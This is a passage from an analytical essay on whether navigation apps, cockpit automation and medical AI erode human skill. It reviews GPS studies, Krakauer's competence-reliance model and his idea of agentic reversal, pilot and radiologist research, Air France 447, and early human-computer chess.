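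The best-known experiment dates from 2008, when phones with GPS were still a novelty. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city. Each route had three turns and was at most a few hundred yards long. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS and 23 used an A4 map. The other 21 had no aid, but a researcher had already walked each route with them. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than either other group, and afterwards drew poor sketch maps of where they had been.

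Jarrett reported that the GPS users drew worse sketches than the map users. But the study's abstract, quoted at length in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (Nova, 2008), reports worse sketches and larger direction errors only relative to the people who had no aid. Those people had walked each route once before, which gave them an advantage over both the GPS users and the map users. The researchers also suggested that the GPS users may have been held back by unfamiliar technology and a small screen that could not always show both the walker and the destination.

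*Online mobile map effect* (Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues, 2021) compared phone and paper maps more directly. Twenty young adults in Kyoto walked one route of about a kilometre with Google Maps on a phone and another with a paper map. After each walk, they had to find their way back without any aid. Four people strayed from the route after using the phone and one after using the paper map. On average, participants named four landmarks they had used with the paper map and three with the phone. They were equally confident about the walk back in both cases, so they didn't seem to notice that they had learned less with the phone.

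Both maps in Kyoto had the route marked, and the researchers did not allow turn-by-turn instructions. Nobody had to plan a route, so planning can't explain the difference. Only the phone showed people where they were, and keeping track of one's own position may be part of how people learn a route. Planning probably matters too. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* compared a tool that displayed a route with a paper map that didn't, and the people who only had to follow the route remembered the scenery less well.

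The same pattern appears in cars. In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, ten people drove a route with a GPS display and eleven drove it with brief spoken directions. When both groups drove it again without help, the GPS group chose correctly at 71% of intersections and the other group at 84%. Experiments like these suggest that people who follow GPS learn less about that route, but they don't show that years of GPS use make someone a worse navigator everywhere.

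### Years of following directions

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a lasting effect. They asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, about their lifetime use of GPS and tested them in virtual mazes without it. One maze had six pairs of paths leading out from a central platform, with an object at the end of one path in each pair. Participants could memorise a movement, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", or learn where the right path lay in the landscape. The researchers then rearranged the paths into new pairs, so that a memorised movement led to the wrong one.

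Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial after this change. In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. These correlations were weak, between −0.2 and −0.3, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5% of the differences between drivers. Most other measures showed no clear relationship with GPS experience.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more on the second trial of the rearranged maze (a correlation of −0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). With so few people, the true correlations could be very different, and the confidence interval for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. Performance on the first trial of the same maze had almost no relationship with GPS use.

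The drivers chose how much to use GPS, so perhaps those with poor or worsening spatial memory used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely because heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance. Drivers who rated themselves highly did slightly worse than the others in the rearranged maze and no better in the second maze. Adjusting for each driver's starting score in the follow-up helps, but it can't rule out that some drivers' memory was already getting worse for other reasons.

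A much larger study found no effect. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, asked more than 800 people in the United States most of Dahmani and Bohbot's questions about GPS reliance. They then had them play Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map, close it and steer a boat to a series of goals. People who relied heavily on GPS took routes about as efficient as everyone else's. The game tests a different part of navigation from the mazes, so the study is not an exact replication, but it makes a large general effect less likely.

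*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use had a small negative correlation with knowledge of an environment (−0.18) and with people's ratings of their own sense of direction (−0.25). It had no reliable relationship with how well people found their way. However, most of the experiments on finding the way let people use the GPS during the task, so they measured capability. Tests of what people know about an environment are closer to measuring competence. In one experiment in the review, GPS users made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass but learned less about the layout.

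The review also gives reasons for caution. Six experiments gave some people GPS and then tested what they had learned. The GPS users knew less than the comparison group in two experiments, did better on at least one measure in two, and did no differently in the other two. Miola and colleagues rated more than two thirds of all the studies in the review at moderate or high risk of bias. How people use GPS may also matter. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024), people who used it to orient themselves scored higher on a map task.

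### Krakauer's two equations

In July 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute proposed a mathematical explanation of why a map and GPS might affect people differently. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), he calls a tool complementary if its users keep what they learned from it after they put it away. A competitive tool makes its users more dependent the more they use it, and they get worse at doing the task without it.

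The model follows two quantities as they change over time, both on a scale from 0 to 1: competence without the tool, c, and reliance, x, which here is the chance that a person passes any given step of the task to the tool. (Krakauer's symbol for competence is the Greek letter iota, but c is easier to read.) Two other quantities stay fixed: the tool's availability, a, and its transparency, τ, which is the share of the tool's working that a user can reconstruct in the mind. The equations are:

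dc/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

dx/dt = βaS(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. In the first, r(1 − x)(τ − c) represents learning. People learn from the share of steps they do themselves, 1 − x, and they learn faster when what they know, c, is further below the most the tool can show them, τ. The other term, μxc, represents forgetting, which increases with the share of steps people hand over, x, and with the skill they have to lose, c. The constants r and μ set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

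In the second equation, βaS(1 − x) represents people taking up the tool, which they do more when it is more available and when S, the temptation to use it, is higher. Temptation falls as competence rises. With Krakauer's baseline settings, S = 1/(1 + e^(12(c − 0.5))), which gives 0.92 for someone with a competence of 0.3 and 0.08 for someone at 0.7. The last term represents people giving the tool up, at a rate of α + ε when it is completely unavailable and at the much lower rate of ε when it is always available.

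By itself, the first equation is a simple "use it or lose it" rule. Someone who always hands over half of the steps ends up with a competence of about 0.45, whether they started as a beginner or an expert. Feedback between the two equations makes the starting point matter. A person whose competence slips is more tempted to use the tool, so they practise less and their competence slips further. A skilled person has little reason to use the tool, so they keep practising and stay skilled.

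### Two people with the same app

Krakauer's baseline values are r = 1, μ = 1.2, β = 3, α = 1, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, which describes a completely transparent tool. If availability is 0.6, people take up the tool at a rate of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and give it up at a rate of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The equations become:

dc/dt = (1 − x)(1 − c) − 1.2xc

dx/dt = 1.8S(1 − x) − 0.5x

Both rates are zero at three points. The reliance figures in the table follow from the second equation.

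| Competence | Reliance | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | The person returns to this point |
| 0.67 | 0.29 | The person moves away, up or down |
| 0.19 | 0.78 | The person returns to this point |

At the lowest point, for example, learning adds 0.22 × 0.81 and forgetting removes 1.2 × 0.78 × 0.19. Both are about 0.18, so competence does not change.

Suppose two delivery riders in the same city start using the same app, with equal access to it. One knows the streets well, with a competence of 0.8, and the other starts at 0.4. If neither relies much on the app at first, the first rider's competence will rise to 0.99 and the second's will fall to 0.19. Both will stay at those levels unless something else changes.

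The dividing line is at about 0.67, but the rider's habits also affect the outcome. A rider who starts at 0.6 but hands over only 5% of the steps will still become highly skilled, while one who starts at 0.75 but hands over 80% will become dependent.

Availability has two tipping points. Below about 0.38, only the skilled state is stable, so everyone eventually reaches it. Above about 0.87, only the dependent state is stable, and competence falls to about 0.07 or lower. Between these levels, the outcome depends on the person's history. A beginner with almost no skill becomes dependent, while a well-trained person stays skilled. This is why Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

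The gap between the two tipping points produces hysteresis, meaning that reversing a change doesn't reverse its effect. Suppose the skilled rider's employer raises the app's availability from 0.6 to 0.9. The rider's competence falls to about 0.06. If the employer then returns availability to 0.6, the rider recovers only to 0.19, because someone who barely knows the streets is still strongly tempted to follow the app. The rider could fully recover only if the employer cut availability below 0.38, and relearning would still take time.

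Krakauer thinks whole societies can get stuck in a similar way. In this part of the model, a tool fails more often when few people use it, so while most people still have the skill, each has a good reason to keep it. Once nearly everyone uses the tool, it rarely fails, and few people have a reason to learn the skill.

### What a tool lets its user learn

Krakauer attributes the difference between a map and GPS to transparency. A map shows how places relate to one another, and a reader can remember those relationships after putting it away. GPS gives the result of a calculation that the driver never sees. Krakauer estimates transparency at 0.93 for the map and 0.25 for GPS, but did not measure either.

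The abacus is the best example of a transparent tool. Expert users have learned its method well enough to calculate without one, by imagining the beads. This uses brain areas involved in vision and space, whereas other people would repeat the numbers to themselves in words. According to Krakauer, randomised trials of mental abacus training found the largest gains after about three years, with limited benefits for other kinds of memory. In a one-year classroom trial, the training worked no better than other teaching methods.

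In the model, users of a tool with transparency below 0.5 can't rise above the skill level at which they are strongly tempted to rely on it. They all become dependent, even those who began as experts. GPS has a transparency of only 0.25.

A tool can also be too large to learn. Krakauer multiplies the limit on competence by 1/(1 + m/B), where m is how much a person would have to learn and B is how much they can learn. He lists language models twice, for two ways of using them. When a user reconstructs and checks an answer, m is 200 and B is 1,000, so the limit falls only from 0.90 to 0.75. When a user just accepts the answer, m is 500 million and the limit is practically zero. These numbers are also Krakauer's own choices. They imply that how much people can learn from a language model depends heavily on how they use it, even though he defines transparency as a property of the tool.

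### When the tool sets the goal

In the two equations, the person always decides what the task is for. Krakauer also describes "agentic reversal", in which this decision passes to the tool. He divides the work into memory (holding information), operations (carrying out steps) and policy (choosing the steps and the goal). Whichever handles policy is the agent, and the other becomes the instrument.

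The model requires three conditions for a reversal:

1. The person is uncertain about the goal.
2. The tool is at least as good as the person at memory and operations.
3. The tool is better than the person at policy, which includes working out what the goal should be.

A commuter who enters a home address has already chosen the goal and leaves only the turns to the app, so the first condition isn't met. It is met when a tourist with a free afternoon asks an app where to go. If the app also has more information about the city, plans faster and is better at picking places the tourist will enjoy, the tourist will have a good afternoon sooner by letting it choose. In the terms used for AI agents, the app then chooses the goal as well as the steps, and the tourist only carries out the plan.

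In the model, the policy goes to whichever of the two is expected to reach the goal sooner. But people often insist on making decisions themselves, such as whom to marry, even when they are slow at it. The model also assumes that the goal already exists and only needs to be identified. A tourist who doesn't know what they want may not have formed a preference yet, in which case there is no correct answer for the app to find faster. The argument works better for a company that knows it wants profit but doesn't know which product to make, because anyone can measure whether the choice succeeded.

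Krakauer says the reversal cannot be undone if the tool's model is too large for a person to learn. That is too strong, since the tourist can close the app and choose a museum without understanding how the app makes its recommendations. The tourist may have a worse afternoon, though, and Krakauer argues on economic grounds that taking back control would not be worthwhile. A company whose competitors all let AI choose their products would have a stronger reason than the tourist not to take back control, which is close to what the transition view predicts.

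### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported part of the model is that people lose skills they don't use. Krakauer relies on a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 data points from 53 studies. People lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after a year without practice their performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. They lost mental skills faster than physical ones. Krakauer fitted curves to these results and estimated that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. The comparison with GPS isn't exact, because a driver who follows an app still sees the streets and makes the turns, whereas the meta-analysis covers skills people didn't use at all.

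Experiments also support the idea that relying on a tool leads people to rely on it more. People who have just used the internet to answer one question are more likely to use it for the next. But this doesn't establish the model's most distinctive claim, that there are two stable states. Krakauer grades the evidence for that claim as moderate and indirect. It comes mainly from aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and so use the autopilot more. Such feedback could also make a gradual decline steeper without creating a tipping point.

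Krakauer rates the evidence that opaque tools destroy competence as "strong", which seems too generous. He cites Ishikawa's 2008 experiment for a difference in spatial memory between map users and GPS users, but the abstract reports that difference only between GPS users and people with no aid. He also cites Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up of 13 drivers, but doesn't discuss the much larger study that found no effect.

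Some evidence suggests that a person's history matters. In *How Does Digital Navigation on Sailboats Affect Spatial Abilities at Sea?*, Müller-Plath tested 40 sailors with paper and digital charts. Digital navigation left them with a worse mental map, but its effect on their awareness of the situation around them depended on how they had navigated before. This fits the model but doesn't show that such differences last.

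Krakauer says that no study has measured the model's quantities together in one system. Dahmani and Bohbot came close by measuring GPS reliance and unaided memory in the same people twice. Drivers whose reliance had grown more tended to decline more steeply on some tests. However, Dahmani and Bohbot didn't control the availability of GPS, so they couldn't look for tipping points.

The exact thresholds, 0.38 and 0.87, also mean little outside the model. Krakauer didn't estimate the baseline values from real users, and different values would change the thresholds. Availability has no unit either, so nobody can say whether a phone in a pocket counts as 0.6 or 0.95, although the model predicts opposite outcomes for an expert at those two levels.

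### The adult with a calculator

Many adults who learned arithmetic at school can still do it after decades of using a calculator. Krakauer says the model predicts this, because people who were well trained before they got the tool keep the skill at an availability of up to 0.87. But that threshold applies to a completely transparent tool. A calculator, much like GPS, shows the answer but not the working. If its transparency were also 0.25, the model would predict that every adult who used one regularly would lose the skill.

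This prediction comes largely from Krakauer's assumption, in his simulations of tools of different transparency, that no one starts with more competence than the tool reveals. A taxi driver who knows 95% of a city and installs an app with a transparency of 0.25 therefore starts the simulation at 0.25, having lost most of their knowledge before their first trip with the app.

Removing this cap wouldn't solve the problem, because the learning term in the first equation depends on τ − c. For the taxi driver, this is 0.25 − 0.95, or −0.70. With a negative learning term, practising would make the driver forget the city, even if they never opened the app. Krakauer limits the model to people who always work with a tool and learn through it. That may describe a beginner who has only ever used GPS, but it doesn't describe someone who learned the streets on foot or from a map and can keep practising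 that way.

The model would be better if the limit depended on everything a person has learned from, not only the tool they use now. An opaque tool would then prevent a beginner from learning the skill, but an expert would lose it only through lack of practice. This fits the adult with a calculator, and a study of older drivers provides some evidence for it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 people aged 65 or over, who had been driving for about 49 years on average. Those who used GPS more often rated their own orientation skills lower, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. This is a weak test, because most of the GPS users turned it on rarely or only for some journeys.

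The revised version would still have trouble with availability. Most adults now carry a calculator on their phone all day, which probably puts availability above 0.87, the level beyond which the model predicts that even a well-trained person's competence will collapse. Perhaps people keep practising small sums because adding 7 and 5 in the head is quicker than taking out a phone. They are much more likely to use the calculator for long division, which many have forgotten how to do. Krakauer similarly expects people to keep the easy operations they practised most. That suggests measuring competence separately for each operation, because someone can be skilled at one part of arithmetic and dependent on a calculator for another.

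### An experiment that could settle it

Krakauer proposes raising a tool's availability until people lose a skill and then lowering it again for the same people. If the model is right, their competence should fall at a high level of availability and return only at a much lower one. He also suggests teaching the same material to two groups, one of which gets the tool before learning the skill and the other after.

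Researchers could do both in a large virtual city. One randomly assigned group would learn the streets from a map before receiving a navigation app. The other would start with the app and get the same map lessons later. Both groups would then have the app on a random 60% of trips for several months. The app's records would show how often people used it when they could, and occasional tests on unfamiliar routes would measure their competence without it. A simple "use it or lose it" rule predicts that the groups will become more alike, because they now have the same access and opportunities to practise. Krakauer's model predicts that they can stay very different indefinitely.

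In a second stage, the researchers would make the app available on 95% of trips and then lower that share in steps, waiting at each step until competence stopped changing. They would compare people's competence at 60% on the way up and on the way down. A control group would stay at 60% throughout, since people might improve or lose interest for other reasons.

They would also need to decide in advance which results would count against the model. In an extended version, Krakauer accounts for the effort of learning and maintaining a skill. If that effort is great enough, the two stable states merge and competence declines smoothly as availability rises. Unless the researchers had measured the effort beforehand, a defender could explain away a negative result by saying that navigation took too much of it.

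To test transparency, half the participants in each group would use an app that shows the whole map and explains its choice of route, while the others would see only an arrow for the next turn. The study should also include people who already know the city well. If these experts kept practising on the remaining trips, but those with the arrow app still lost their knowledge while those with the map app didn't, Krakauer would be right that an opaque tool can ruin an expert. If they lost equally little with both apps, opaque tools would mainly endanger people who hadn't yet learned the skill.

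## Pilots and doctors: what happens to experts who supervise a machine

Under the tool view, more and more people will spend their working day controlling a machine that does what they used to do. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. They enter the route into a computer, and the autopilot flies most of it while they watch the instruments. Some doctors now work in a similar way, with software that marks suspicious spots on a screen. Researchers have studied how well both groups perform when the machine is off.

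### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted much of what later research found. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where a few operators look after a continuous process, but it also takes examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with an engineer who thinks human operators are slow and unreliable, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it isn't working.

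Taking over from a machine requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the process like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal.

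Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. They learn this mostly by running it, and they find the knowledge harder to recall if they seldom use it. When they take over, they need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do that.

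Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down figures without taking them in.

If the machine also makes decisions, the operator can't check them as they happen, because a computer works faster and takes more into account than a person does. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to rely on that judgement to approve the computer's decisions.

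Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She pointed out that the supervisors of her day had learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies.

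Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with measures such as alerts and automatic circuit breakers, and Bainbridge recommended similar ones. A circuit breaker works well when stopping does little harm, as with much office software, but an aircraft can't simply stop in the air. An alert helps only if the person who answers it still understands the work.

### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. They flew with different amounts of automation into an airport that most of them had never visited. A copilot followed their orders but did not point out their mistakes.

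The pilots could still steer well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Yet when they flew into the airport without either, they went off course only once in 48 attempts. They missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

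The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. In one test they had to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on the chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. The pilots made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next.

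The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's warning messages and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't investigate. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 slowed down so much that they set off the stall warning, which means the wings are about to lose lift. Half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

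About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20% of the time when they used the navigation computer and 5% of the time when they didn't. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. But the correlation may arise because some people are less attentive both at work and in a simulator, and a study of 16 pilots is too small to tell which explanation is right.

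Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older study, reported in 1971 by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly.

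The pilots kept their manual skill better than the judgement they would need to supervise the machine. This fits poorly with the tool view, which implies that people will need less technical skill and more judgement as machines improve.

### Recent practice and long experience

Manual skill also declines, though more subtly. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand, following the radio signals that mark the path to the runway. Half flew long-haul and half short-haul, with captains and first officers in each group. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

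Casner and colleagues probably found less decline because they counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged smaller deviations too. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) also found a worrying decline. Thirty airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

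In Krakauer's model, skilled people keep practising because they feel little temptation to use the tool. A long-haul pilot has less choice, because flight length and airline rules largely determine how often the pilot flies by hand. Even an excellent pilot can therefore get rusty.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. That night over the Atlantic, while the captain was resting, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at high altitude and in turbulence.

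The correct response was to keep the plane's pitch and thrust under control while the pilots worked out what had failed. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

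The airline had never taught the copilots the skill they needed, so they could not have lost it. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew it was coming. They had not trained in flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the autopilot is normally in control. Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators applies here, because automation can prevent people from learning a skill as well as cause them to lose it.

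The investigators also found serious problems with the cockpit. It displayed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent during part of the stall. At least twice, the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the warning started again, then stopped when he pulled the nose back up. Other crews had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings in similar incidents. Either better training or clearer instruments might have saved the flight.

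### What regulators ask of pilots

American airlines must now train their pilots to recover from stalls and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable, but the Federal Aviation Administration only gives advice about hand flying on ordinary flights. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) notes that pilots usually fly manually only during take-off and landing, and recommends that airlines encourage them to fly by hand from time to time, including entire departures and arrivals and potentially whole flights.

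The FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable because Haslbeck and Hoermann's results show that recent practice matters but don't show how much a pilot needs. But an airline can follow the advice while its pilots get very little practice.

European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages manual practice in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights, but doesn't require it. European airlines' policies range from full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to consider carefully when pilots should practise with passengers on board.

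The FAA has good reason to be careful about encouraging manual flying, since it credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement in flight safety. Practising by hand on a normal flight makes that flight slightly less precise, but it improves the pilot's flying in a rare emergency. A pilot who steers by hand but follows the flight director doesn't practise working out where to go, which is what Casner's pilots had trouble with. The FAA's advice accounts for this by defining manual flying broadly enough to include navigating without a moving map.

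### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medicine has much less evidence of this kind, and the best-known study is about colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. A higher rate lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer. AI software can watch the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

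*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced this software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out all 1,443 examinations. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk said the result surprised him and blamed it partly on overreliance, according to Fortune (2025).

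The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned only some of the centres to use it. The patients in the later months may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have been falling anyway. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. Detection fell at all four centres, so a problem at one centre can't explain the whole result, though The Hospitalist reported that the size of the fall varied greatly.

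Figures in The Hospitalist also suggest that the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before AI was introduced and 0.28 afterwards. That is about 50 in the first 795 examinations and 41 in the later 648, or roughly 6 per 100 in both periods. These numbers are too small to rule out a real change in either direction.

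AI seems to help doctors find mostly small growths. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. Most of the difference came from tiny adenomas, and AI had no clear effect on how often doctors found advanced ones. Perhaps doctors get used to the software pointing out small growths and search for them less carefully.

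If that is what happened in Poland, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for a prompt rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. A few weeks without AI might be enough to break the habit, so a hospital would need to know which problem it had before deciding how to retrain its staff.

If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a study that compares the same doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit. It would be better to compare doctors who use AI with doctors who have never used it. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have both groups work without it for two months. If the AI group did worse at first but soon caught up, the problem was probably a habit of relying on AI.

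Randomised trials found that AI increased detection in colonoscopy, but more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on this benefit, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

### Reading mammograms

The evidence that AI helps is stronger in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. An early analysis found that this reduced the number of readings by 44%. Screening with AI did not seem to miss more cancers. In the final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, there were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the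 AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group.

MASAI didn't test whether the radiologists' own skill changed. It randomised the women rather than the radiologists, so the same radiologist could read mammograms from both groups. If using AI made radiologists worse at reading without it, their readings in the standard group would have been worse too.

This way of using AI offers some reason for optimism because it gives radiologists regular practice at difficult cases. Pilots may go years without an emergency, but a radiologist who reads the highest-risk mammograms sees suspicious ones all the time. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience.

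Even experienced radiologists can be too willing to accept a machine's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to a little under half, so experience gave them some protection but did not make them a reliable safeguard against the machine's errors. The experiment tested the radiologists with a suggestion in front of them, so it doesn't show whether they had become worse at reading mammograms without one.

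### More radiologists than ever

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but said people should stop training radiologists immediately.

Hospitals did the opposite. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Radiologists were also using AI more. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used it, up from 20% in 2018.

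Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

That distinction explains much of what happened. Radiologists read images, but they also advise other doctors, talk to patients and decide which scans to do. At Mayo, AI measures the volume of a kidney, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes of tracing its outline by hand. The radiologist still has to decide what the measurement means for the patient.

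Making a task faster can increase demand for the people who do it. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors order two and a half times as many scans, a hospital will need 25% more radiologists. If doctors order only 50% more scans, it will need 25% fewer. So although the profession has grown so far, it may not keep growing.

It also doesn't show that each radiologist can still read a scan without help as well as before. Someone who no longer traces kidneys will probably get slower at it and may get worse. That matters little while the software works, but it matters if the hospital expects the radiologist to notice when the software is wrong. Airlines still employ pilots too, but many of them can no longer navigate reliably without a computer.

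Radiologists who trained before AI became common can draw on years of unaided practice, as the Polish doctors could. People who start training now may never get that practice. A hospital could test its radiologists' own skill by having them read a set of old scans without AI every year, much as airlines test their pilots in simulators. If it used scans with known outcomes, it could also find out whether the new generation ever reaches the standard of the old one.

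## Chess and Go: when the human stopped improving the team's result

Supporters of both views use chess as an example, and it has unusually good records. Tournament organisers have kept the results of games between people, machines and teams of both, which players call "centaurs".

### From Deep Blue to Advanced Chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all. As world champion, he defeated IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996. A year later he lost the rematch 3½–2½, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion in a standard match, as Friedel (2026) recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. By 2010, Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), a $50 program on a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

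After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered what would happen if people and computers played as partners. He called this Advanced Chess and tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, where he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a computer's help. The match ended 3–3. Shortly before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a match of quick games, according to William Hartston in *Chess* (1998). The computers may have saved Topalov from the kind of mistake Kasparov usually punished, though six games are too few to be sure.

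### Two amateurs with three computers

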